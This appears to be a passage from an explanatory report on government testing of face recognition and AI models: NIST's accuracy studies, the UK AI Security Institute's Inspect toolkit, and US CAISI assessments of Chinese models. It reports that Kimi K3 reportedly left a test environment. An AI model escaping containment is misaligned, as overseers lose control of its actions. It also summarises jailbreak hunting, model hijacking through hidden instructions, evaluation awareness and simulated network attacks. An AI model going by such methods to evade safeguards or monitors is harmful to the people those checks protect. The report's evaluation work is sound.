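| 0.5 | 2 | 0.2% | 500 | 0.5% |
| 0.6 | 10 | 1% | 20 | 0.02% |
| 0.7 | 60 | 6% | 1 | 0.001% |

Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes more missed matches. At an airport gate that compares travellers with their own passports, a threshold of 0.6 would turn away 1 in 100 honest travellers, who could try again, and let through about 1 in 5,000 impostors. That might be acceptable at a gate, but if police used the same threshold to compare one photograph with a database of a million people, they could expect about 200 false matches from a single search. Even a threshold of 0.7 would produce about 10.

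An accuracy figure therefore means little without the threshold. The American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, reported that Amazon's software, set to its default threshold of 80%, had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots. Amazon replied that its instructions recommended 99% for police work, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Amazon's objection to the test was fair, but many customers would presumably have kept the default too.

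### The 2019 study of demographic differences

In December 2019 NIST published its best-known study of face recognition, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). It tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were American mugshots, photographs from applications for visas and immigration benefits, and pictures taken at border crossings.

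Most real systems apply one threshold to everybody, so the study did too. Many academic researchers had adjusted the threshold for each group until the false match rates were equal, then compared the missed matches. That method hides any difference in false matches.

The differences in false matches were the larger problem. False match rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while rates of missed matches usually varied by a factor of less than 3. In the application photographs, false matches were most common among people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and least common among Eastern Europeans. False match rates were two to five times as high for women as for men, and were also higher for children and the elderly. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates.

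Missed matches followed a different pattern. Black people had the lowest rates in the mugshots, but in the lower-quality border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest. The study attributes this difference to image quality, since police take mugshots with equipment set up to photograph people of all races well.

Demographic differences were much smaller in some algorithms than in others. Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the mix of faces used in training matters. Algorithms from a few developers, including Idemia and NEC, had no detectable demographic difference in false matches when searching a database. NEC's was also, on many measures, the most accurate that NIST had tested. Large gaps between groups were therefore avoidable, at least in database searches.

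Grother and colleagues declined to average results across algorithms, comparing this to averaging the temperatures in Montreal and Miami. A customer normally uses one algorithm and needs to know how that one performs. The researchers did not try to explain what caused the differences, so the study can't show how much improving the training data would help.

### How people used the results

A NIST official presented the findings to the House oversight committee in January 2020. The Security Industry Association, a trade group whose members sell facial recognition systems, interpreted the same data favourably in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*. It emphasised the algorithms with "undetectable" differences, although the study had found differences in most of the algorithms, and said that key government programmes already used the most accurate technology.

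Virginia law uses NIST's tests to determine which face recognition algorithms police may use. Since July 2022, an algorithm must have found at least 98% of true matches on a relevant dataset in a NIST report, with minimal differences between demographic groups. The law does not set a false match rate, so it relies on the threshold NIST chooses. Other restrictions were less influenced by NIST's 2019 demographic study, and San Francisco banned police use of face recognition seven months before it was published.

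NIST has kept pressure on developers by publishing each algorithm's best and worst false match rates across groups. The chief scientist of one leading company told the Federation of American Scientists that the results had helped the company find and reduce racial differences. But the federation compared successive products from several companies and found that some had narrowed the gaps within two or three years, others had not, and a few had got worse.

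### Results in 2025 and 2026

By March 2026, developers had submitted more than 350 algorithms to the one-to-one test, according to the trade site Biometric Update. The federation reports that the best algorithm on mugshots missed about 1 true match in 500, at a threshold that allowed one false match per million comparisons. Error rates have roughly halved every two years over several decades.

The demographic gaps have not closed. In NIST's results from March 2025, the top algorithm's false match rate was about 1 in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about 1 in 50 for West African women over 65. Across the ten best algorithms, West Africans had on average about 23 times as many false matches as Eastern Europeans. Ratios for small groups are imprecise, and photographs from different countries may differ in lighting or in how often they are labeled with the wrong name. One vendor's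 chief scientist puts the racial gap in practice at only about 1.5 times. The vendor has an interest in a low figure, but NIST's ratios come from its own set of photographs and may not hold for others.

Age is another source of error. Grother's slides include a test of software from Clearview AI, which supplies many American police forces. When NIST searched for people first photographed as young teenagers ten years earlier, the software missed 15.5% of the females and 22.3% of the males.

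### What a good score leaves open

Participation is voluntary, and some companies do not take part. NIST does not require the software to be on sale, so companies may submit prototypes. A police force that buys a product from a highly ranked company may therefore not get the version that earned the ranking. Grother and colleagues advise owners to test their own algorithm on their own images.

The photographs are also better than many that police use. NIST warned in its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) that its low error rates came mostly from excellent mugshots of cooperative people. The algorithm that did best on mugshots missed about 1 match in 500 with them, but about 1 in 30 when it searched visa photographs for the person in a kiosk image. Blurred surveillance images can be far harder to match. NIST has since added a test on video of people who are not posing for the camera, but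 nobody has a large collection of poor surveillance images with confirmed identities.

Police also often use the software differently. In an investigation, they may set the threshold to zero and ask for a fixed number of the closest faces, such as 50. The software then returns 50 people even if the suspect is not in the database. NIST's false match rates are not useful for judging such a search, because the result depends on the officer who looks through the list.

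By March 2026, at least nine wrongful arrests after face recognition errors had been documented in the United States, and most of the victims were Black. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in custody for an assault he did not commit, after software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face and police steered a witness towards him. In another case, a detective thought a suspect looked like the actor Woody Harrelson and searched the database with a photograph of Harrelson, which would have been unsound however accurate the algorithm was.

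More accurate software can strengthen some objections to face recognition, because an error-free system would be better at tracking protesters. Montana and Utah require police to get a warrant before using the technology, and Maryland limits police use to serious crimes. Legislators can use NIST's figures to judge how often innocent people will come under suspicion, but not to decide how much surveillance a free society should accept.

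### The AI Technology Evaluation

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, or AITE, extends the hidden-data method to models that can read both text and images. Under a road map dated 24 July (NIST, 2026), outside organisations supply unpublished datasets and a task for each, and developers submit models. All models are tested on the same data and scored the same way, and NIST publishes the results by name with their uncertainty.

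NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests at launch:

| Test | What the task supports | Trials | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | Tuning tiny devices that trap single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Genome variant curation | Checking differences between a person's DNA and a reference | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Public safety events | Spotting emergencies in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

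A detection cost function combines missed events and false alarms, weighted by how much each matters. Suppose model A misses 5% of emergencies and raises false alarms on 20% of ordinary images, while model B misses 2% and raises false alarms on 60%. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, A has the lower cost, 0.7 against 0.8. If it counts twenty times as much, B has the lower cost, 1.0 against 1.2. The evaluator therefore has to choose the weights before anyone can rank the models.

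Little is known yet about how models perform. The programme started with results from one model. The overview calls it "Example Model 1" and describes it as an open-source model from autumn 2025, but doesn't give its scores. Testing of submitted models was due to begin in August. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tasks, but for now it will accept only a few more. NIST's *FAQs* warn readers not to expect similar performance on new data or tasks.

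Wilson (2026) describes AITE as part of a wider federal effort to get developers to submit models voluntarily. AITE's first tests do not cover hacking or weapons, which a separate NIST centre for frontier models handles. Developers of the most valuable models may also hesitate to give NIST a copy the way face recognition companies do. If they instead let NIST query a model on their own servers, the developers could see the test questions.

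### Can anyone measure "dangerous capability"?

Like face recognition, AITE's opening tasks have answers that experts can check. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, so what is being measured is clear, even though some files have the wrong name and the software often mistakes identical twins for the same person.

"Dangerous capability" is much less clear. A government that asks whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon must first decide what counts as help, who is receiving it, and what that person could have done without the model. It must then find a test that is safe to run, perhaps a set of written questions about laboratory methods. A high score would show that the model can answer the questions, but not that a beginner could follow the advice or obtain the materials. "Safety" is broader still, because it also depends on who uses the model and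 what safeguards it has.

Social scientists face the same problem when they measure poverty or democracy. They have to define the concept, choose indicators for it, and check whether the indicators agree with other evidence and predict the outcomes they should. People who see AI evaluation as a form of social science want testers to establish construct validity in this way before reporting a number.

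Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) make a similar case in *Reality Check*. They want the people affected by a system to help define the concepts being measured in clear, neutral terms, and they warn that turning complex social questions into scores can create a false sense of objectivity. They also criticise the use of tests designed for other purposes, such as college admission exams. Exam scores are informative about students partly because people who can answer the questions usually have related skills, which a model may lack. Five of the paper's authors work at NPL, so some metrologists share this concern.

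A narrower concept can still be measured well. The American unemployment rate, for example, counts people who have no job, are available for work and have recently looked for it, rather than measuring economic hardship as a whole. It leaves out those who have given up looking, but economists know what it covers and can compare it from month to month. AI testers could likewise report how often a model breaks into a specified kind of practice network, with stated tools and a stated budget, instead of claiming to measure "cyber danger".

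NIST's 2019 study took a similar approach to race, a social category with no agreed boundaries. For most of the photographs it had only the country of birth, so Grother and colleagues used 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration and stated that birthplace was a proxy for race. The study therefore provided a useful measure of differences by birthplace, though it captured racial differences imperfectly.

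In August 2026 NIST published a draft framework for organisations that want to design their own AI evaluations. It encourages them to start by stating a "measurement concept", on which each test then produces data, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Stating the concept should make it easier to see what a score is supposed to mean, though an organisation may still choose the wrong concept.

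The drawback of narrowing the concept is that someone still has to argue from results on the practice network to the danger outside it. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) compares laboratory tests of AI to clinical trials, which doctors supplement by watching for side effects after a drug goes on sale. Schwartz and Waters are promoting their own forum for gathering such evidence, but the wrongful arrests support their point, since no one could have predicted from NIST's scores that a detective would search for Woody Harrelson. Watching models in use is a poor way to find the rarest dangers, however, so for the gravest risks governments will have to rely on narrow tests and explain why they think the results matter.

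## The UK AI Security Institute and Inspect, its open testing software

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation tests models that developers choose to submit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tries to test the most powerful models before their public release, so its results reach the government earlier, but it depends on companies for access. AISI also gives away Inspect, the software it uses for many of its tests, so that other laboratories can run similar tests and check its methods.

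### From safety to security

The British government set up a taskforce on advanced AI in 2023 under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. That November, as Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which Hogarth still chairs.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), a trade body's copy of the announcement, the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, including crime. The institute still studies other risks, including whether people become emotionally dependent on chatbots and whether a model could escape human control.

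The institute receives £80 million a year, a figure Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service, gave in a speech on 5 December 2026. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Metreweli compared it with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion, which is at least 25,000 times as much. The comparison exaggerates the gap in spending on testing, because much of the £2 trillion pays for chips and data centres.

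More than 100 of the institute's staff are technical specialists. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with attracting top technical talent despite paying less than private companies.

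### What the institute can require

AISI is not a regulator and cannot compel a company to share a model, report an accident or delay a release. It can test a model that is on sale or free to download, as anyone can. It needs the developer's consent to test a model before release, or to test a company's own hosted model with its safeguards switched off.

In the autumn of 2026 the government had to work to keep this access. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI, describes weeks of talks with developers and the US government, at a gathering in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York. The talks succeeded, and by 12 October AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But AISI's access seems to depend partly on the US government as well as on the companies. A developer that disliked a finding could also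 stop sharing its models, much as a software vendor can switch to a more lenient laboratory.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined the problem in November. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identified ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to demand access to models, require incident reports or halt a release. It also pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

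Parliament was already considering a partial remedy. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is mainly meant to protect essential services such as hospitals, energy and water. In October the government proposed adding a new clause. Smith (2026), who opposes the clause, reads it in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* as letting the government inspect AI companies, test their systems and require them to run their own tests, with penalties for refusing. A developer could be covered if, for example, an energy company relied on its model. This is narrower than a general duty to submit every advanced model before release.

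The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November. The bill was still going through Parliament four days later, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

In the December speech, Metreweli called for developers to give independent researchers access to models before release, and compared this to safety checks on aircraft and medicines. The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests. He argued that most advanced AI comes from the United States and China, and that developers might withhold it from Britain if Britain regulated alone. The government instead plans to pursue an international agreement when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

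Some evidence supports Reynolds's worry. Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Smith cites, found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. But Britain had no general testing law, so the 7% figure doesn't measure the effect of such a law. Companies also want British customers, which gives the government some bargaining power, though less than the United States or the EU has.

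### What its tests have found

In December 2025 the institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public account of two years of testing on more than 30 advanced systems. One of the report's main measures is the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete alone. Experts estimate how long each task would take a skilled person, and the testers work out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months.

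The pace soon increased. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the institute estimated the length of tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the length grows 5.9-fold in a year, compared with 2.8-fold when it doubles every eight months. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted. This is strong evidence of fast progress on the institute's own tasks. However, the lengths are experts' estimates and the tasks cover a narrow set of skills, so a model that completes a one-hour task cannot necessarily replace a security engineer for an hour.

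In an AISI biology study, two groups tried to write instructions for a laboratory procedure involving a virus. One group consisted of people without scientific training who used advanced models, and the other had only the internet. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high in the group with AI, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Because this is a ratio of odds, the success rates differed by a smaller factor. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the same ratio would imply that about 54% of the AI group did.

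The comparison group shows what people could do without AI, which a model's score on written questions cannot show. But the study covers only writing instructions, not carrying them out.

AISI also tests safeguards, the protections meant to stop a model from helping with such requests. Its staff look for *jailbreaks*, ways of getting round these safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a visit in May 2026, when a reporter watched four experts try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they turned to a custom algorithm.

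By the end of 2025 the institute had found a weakness in every system it had tested, but some safeguards had become much harder to beat. The institute's experts needed minutes to find a general jailbreak for one model and several hours for another released six months later, about 40 times as much effort, according to the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The extra effort would discourage a casual user more than a well-funded group, and it applies only to certain types of harmful request.

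AISI withholds the details of its most sensitive tests to prevent misuse. It also acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do, so its scores are better treated as minimums.

### One result from two governments

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI, which is unrelated to Singapore's Moonshot testing toolkit, released a model called Kimi K3. It planned to release the model's weights, the parameters people need to run it on their own computers, by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested the model's hacking ability. CAISI (2026) published the preliminary result on 23 July in both institutes' names.

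One of the two tests the institutes used was ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University that contains 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches toward taking control of the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best at hacking among models with downloadable weights. Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the strongest American models did so in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

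In the other test, called The Last Ones, a model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models completed it in six and seven.

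*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (AppSec Adventures, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete this attack, in three of ten attempts. Anthropic had announced that model only in April, so a downloadable model completed the attack within a few months of it, although less reliably.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it includes the progress made in failed attempts. The simulated network was easier to attack than a well-run real one because it had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

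The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets versions with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The models may therefore differ less in what an ordinary criminal could do with them than in their scores.

The joint result gave both governments the same evidence within a week, before anyone could download the model. But AISI and CAISI ran a shared test and published one set of numbers, so readers can't see whether the two teams would have reached the same scores separately, as they could in the equivalent of a key comparison. Because the two governments are allies, their agreement may also be less convincing in China than a result that a Chinese laboratory had reproduced.

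Neither institute could require Moonshot AI to change its plans. The company later released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. AISI had said it would run the same tests it had used on other downloadable models once the weights were available. It could run only some tests on the hosted version, so Kimi K3's overall ability was more uncertain than that of its rivals.

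### How Inspect works

Such a test needs software to give each task to the model, carry out the model's commands safely, mark the answers and keep records. AISI wrote Inspect to do this and released it free in May 2024. It is a toolkit for the programming language Python, and testers build evaluations from its parts.

AISI's documentation includes a short example in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, on a computer. The table shows how the parts fit together.

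| Part | Purpose | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Holds the tasks and the correct answers | A file of puzzles, each with its flag |
| Solver | Sets the steps between the task and the answer | An agent that reasons, acts and looks at the result, over and over |
| Tools | Let the model take actions | A command line and a to-do list |
| Sandbox | Isolates the model's actions from the tester's own computer | A Docker container, a sealed-off environment for running software |
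| Scorer | Marks the answer | A pass if the flag appears in it |
| Log | Records what happened | The messages, commands, settings and scores |

Suppose a laboratory runs this example with 20 puzzles. For the first one, Inspect starts a fresh container and prompts the model to explore the system and find the flag. The model outputs a command to list the files, and Inspect runs it inside the container and returns the list. One file has an odd name, so the model opens it and finds a password, which it uses to open a second file containing the flag. The model then submits the flag, and the scorer marks it correct.

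On another puzzle the model submits the wrong text. The example allows three attempts, so the model can keep looking and answer again. After the last puzzle, Inspect calculates the score and saves the log.

Say the model finds 8 flags on its first attempt and 4 more on its second or third. Its score is 12 out of 20, or 60%. A laboratory that allowed only one attempt would report 40% for the same model on the same puzzles. With only 20 puzzles, the 95% margin of error is also wide, at about 21 percentage points either way.

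The scorer has to be designed as carefully as the puzzles. Checking whether the correct text appears anywhere in the answer works well for a flag, because a model is unlikely to guess a long random string. It works badly for ordinary questions. In another AISI example, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to a pantry, and the model must say where Hannah will look for it. A model could pass the simple check by answering "the bucket or the pantry". The example instead uses a second AI model to grade the answer, which can recognise a hedge but may make mistakes.

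Sandboxes are harder to engineer. AISI found that some existing ones could run a model's code safely but didn't let the model use files or the internet, which a realistic test may require. It built and released add-ons that let testers choose a suitable environment. Containment matters more when models have more realistic access. In August 2026, Kimi K3 reportedly left a test environment.

### What another laboratory can repeat

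A complete log, unlike a published percentage, lets outsiders check the marking without running the model again. In the example, they could count how many flags the model found on its first attempt, or apply a stricter scorer to the saved answers. They could also see whether the model failed a puzzle because it lacked the skill, refused to try, or ran into a broken tool.

A laboratory that also has the code, the puzzles and the same model can repeat the whole test. Its score should be similar but not identical, since a model may approach a puzzle differently each time. For this reason, AISI normally ran each task in its trends report ten times per model.

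The other laboratory often lacks some of these things. The best test questions may be secret, as NIST's face photographs are. The Canadian member of the international network of AI institutes argues for as much openness as possible, but would withhold datasets about weapons and hacking, along with details of jailbreaks. When the questions are withheld, outsiders can inspect the method but cannot tell whether a particular question was ambiguous or had the wrong answer in the answer key.

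The model may also have changed, since companies update the models they host and sometimes retire old versions. Downloadable weights avoid this problem because a copy stays the same unless someone alters it.

Access is the remaining obstacle to repeating the joint assessment. Another laboratory with Kimi K3's weights and enough computing power could repeat the ExploitBench half, because that test is public. But it could not repeat the comparison with the strongest American models unless their developers agreed to switch off the safeguards.

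### Who uses Inspect

AISI uses Inspect for many of its own tests of advanced models. Outside evaluators, including Apollo Research, have also adopted it. METR, an American non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, switched to Inspect from a platform it had built itself. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AI safety non-profits around the world use the institute's tools.

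Ecosyste.ms' *Inspect* counted 286 *forks* of the project, which are copies that other programmers make to change the code. That count is old, and making a fork takes one click, so it is weak evidence of serious use. The growing collection of ready-made tests is stronger evidence, because someone has to write and maintain each one. Socket's *inspect-ai*, a copy of the project's description, puts the collection at more than 200 tests. One set of programming problems has 5,000 items. Another organisation, Meridian Labs, hosts some of the tests.

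AISI intended Inspect for governments and companies from the start. OpenUK's *Case Study* (2024) describes it as shared infrastructure for researchers, safety organisations, governments and the developers of the most advanced models. In 2026 AISI added an *Engineering Playbook*, a guide to the methods behind its tests, and presented it in Seoul that July to the other institutes. The network's three joint testing exercises gave institutes another reason to agree on tools and settings.

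It is harder to show that a developer has changed a decision because of an Inspect test. AISI says its pre-release testing has found dozens of vulnerabilities, but much of that work depended on expert staff and early access, which other users do not get by downloading Inspect.

### One tool for everyone

Inspect's most obvious benefit is that it saves work. A small institute can start with tested software and spend its money on better questions. Newcomers can also use it. Soon after the release, a user new to AI evaluation posted *AI Safety Institute's Inspect hello world example for AI* and found that the package removed a lot of repetitive programming. Because the software was open, the same user could also question how closely the scorer should depend on the solver, and raised the matter publicly with the developers.

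Shared software also makes disagreements easier to investigate. If two laboratories using Inspect report scores of 40% and 60% for the same model, they can compare logs and find that one allowed the model three attempts. If each had written its own software, the cause could be anywhere in thousands of lines of code.

But agreement between institutes is less convincing when they use the same software. Suppose a fault in Inspect stopped every command after a few seconds, so that a model scored 40% when it could have scored 60%. Ten institutes using the same version would all report about 40%, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Laboratories A and B in the invented weighing example might have agreed for the same reason.

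Metrologists guard against error by measuring the same quantity in different ways, as with the Kibble balance and the silicon sphere. AI institutes could do the same by running a sample of important tests in separately written software. This would reduce the savings from sharing software, so it makes most sense where a low score might persuade a government that a model is safe.

Public tests can also leak into training data, so that a score partly measures memory. Laboratories can use Inspect without publishing their questions, by loading a secret dataset into the public software. But a model that has learned Inspect's standard instructions might recognise them, and this evaluation awareness could distort the result. Testers can reduce that risk by rewriting the instructions, though this makes results somewhat harder to compare.

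The last objection is that a British government body maintains software that other countries depend on. The institute's budget and priorities can change, as its name did in 2025. Some governments may also distrust testing software from an institute with close links to British intelligence, particularly after the US standards body NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator widely believed to contain an NSA backdoor.

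Open code makes both problems manageable. Inspect's MIT licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, so another institute could maintain its own copy if Britain stopped. Outsiders can also read the code, whereas nobody could tell from the NSA's two constants whether someone knew the secret number. But only institutes with skilled programmers can make use of this access. Smaller ones will probably install each update without checking it, so countries that rely on Inspect would do well to share the cost of reviewing and maintaining it.

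## The US government's AI testing centre at NIST

AISI's partner in the Kimi K3 assessment was a small centre inside NIST that has had three names since 2023. In June 2026 the White House reportedly told it to stop publishing its findings on advanced AI models. It has since published three more assessments, all of Chinese models.

### Three names in three years

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 on President Biden's instructions (Mitchell, 2026). In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". NIST (2025) described CAISI as the AI industry's main government contact for testing and joint research.

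The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST has not given a date for the change, but it happened in the autumn of 2026. The centre still used its old name in an assessment published on 17 September, and the Associated Press was using the new one by 8 November. The likely cause is Executive Order 14434 of 29 September, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". The NASA web page *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024) now carries a note that NASA is changing its wording because of the order. NIST last edited its own AI topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September, the day after the order.

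"Super intelligence" here means AI in general, so the new name does not limit the centre to testing systems cleverer than people. The centre's tasks have hardly changed. According to SSTI, a group that follows American science policy, the list in June 2025 began with guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, followed by voluntary agreements with developers. The list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* begins the same way, with "SI" in place of "AI".

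Under that list, the centre is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, and to compare American systems with those of adversaries. It is also to help ensure American dominance of international standards and to resist unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology. Those last two duties are unusual for a measurement body, and they give foreign readers of its reports on Chinese models some reason to wonder whether it is testing impartially or representing American trade interests.

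### Testing before release

The centre relies on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models because it cannot make developers hand them over. Companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since the Biden administration. On 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These agreements build on earlier partnerships, with renegotiated terms.

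NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that developers often give the centre a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies may take part in the testing and give feedback through a task force the centre runs. The agreements also allow testing on classified systems, which matters if a test question is a military secret.

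In the same announcement, NIST reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The figure covers tests done before and after a model's release, whether or not the results were published. NIST lists only a handful of public reports on named models, so most of the centre's testing was already out of public view before anyone reported an order to stop publishing.

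### What a published report contains

The centre's reports on Chinese models are its most detailed public work. In September 2025 the centre found that models from the company DeepSeek were behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). In May 2026 it put the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

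In July CAISI published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a model with downloadable weights from the Beijing company Z.ai. The table gives some of the report's results, each as a percentage with its standard error. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview are Anthropic models, and GPT-5.5 is OpenAI's.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
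| ExploitBench (hacking, public) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | Not tested | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| CTF Archive (hacking, public) | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| PortBench (software, private) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
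| SMT 2025 (mathematics, public) | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 95.7 ± 1.3 | 95.7 ± 1.3 | 98.7 ± 0.7 | 95.0 ± 3.5 |

GPT-5.5 beats GLM-5.2 by about 6 points on the public software test and by 36 on PortBench, which the centre wrote and keeps private. The gap may be smaller on the public test because GLM-5.2 saw its problems or similar ones in training, although the tests also differ in difficulty and in the tasks they contain. Z.ai's announcement placed its model's coding ability roughly between those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the centre found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a private test.

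The mathematics test has stopped being useful for ranking these models, since all five score 95% or more.

The centre converts such scores into claims like "eight months behind" using *item response theory*, a statistical method that examiners developed to compare students who sat different papers. The method estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability, and puts the models on a single scale. A gap of 400 points on that scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves half of a set of equally hard tasks, a model 400 points higher should solve about 91% of them, and one 200 points higher about 76%. The centre then looks for an earlier American model with about the same score. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025, so it was about six months behind overall. In hacking it matched Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of about four months.

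The method can also fill gaps, as when the centre estimated DeepSeek's score on the CTF Archive from a subset of the tasks. But a single scale hides how models differ. GPT-5.5 has the highest score on one of the hacking tests and Mythos Preview is far ahead on the other, so which is better at hacking depends on the mix of tests.

The report also describes its test conditions well. The staff downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on servers they controlled, in the compressed form that Z.ai seems to use for its own customers. They reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that they had set up the model correctly. They used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics and disclosed that scores were 5–10% lower without it.

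Even so, the standard errors account only for chance, not for differences in settings between tests. Two weeks after the centre completed this report, its joint assessment with AISI put GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4% here. Chance could just about explain the gap, but different settings may have contributed.

The report's safety findings are mixed, which makes it more credible, since a centre that only wanted to discredit Chinese products would probably have left out the favourable results. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but did not refuse any of 10 practical tasks that involved building an attack. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, although the test measured how detailed the answers were, not whether they were correct. None of 31 publicly known attacks could *hijack* it, which means tricking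 a model into obeying instructions hidden in, say, an email it is reading.

### Guidance for other testers

The centre also publishes advice on how to test. NIST AI 800-2, a draft from January 2026, covers automated tests of language models. It describes how to choose a test that suits the evaluator's purpose, run it, and analyse and report the results.

A companion document, NIST AI 800-3, argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their numbers. For example, a laboratory that reports a score of 39% on 285 hacking tasks might be describing those tasks alone or estimating how the AI model would do on all similar tasks. The broader estimate is more useful but less certain. NIST AI 800-4 collects what practitioners say about monitoring AI after its release.

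None of this guidance is binding, but government buyers could give it some force. The centre has agreed with the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, to support the evaluation of AI when agencies buy it. Taylor's plan for standardised tests also depends on government purchasing.

### From April to August 2026

In April the administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as the centre's head, and Chris Fall took over. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wrote in a letter that many people blamed the removal on the administration's hostility to Anthropic (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

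The May agreements came next. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called them a sharp change for a White House that had put speed first. NIST's list of the centre's news no longer includes the announcement, and Khanna's letter cites reports that the centre had removed documents about its agreements with companies.

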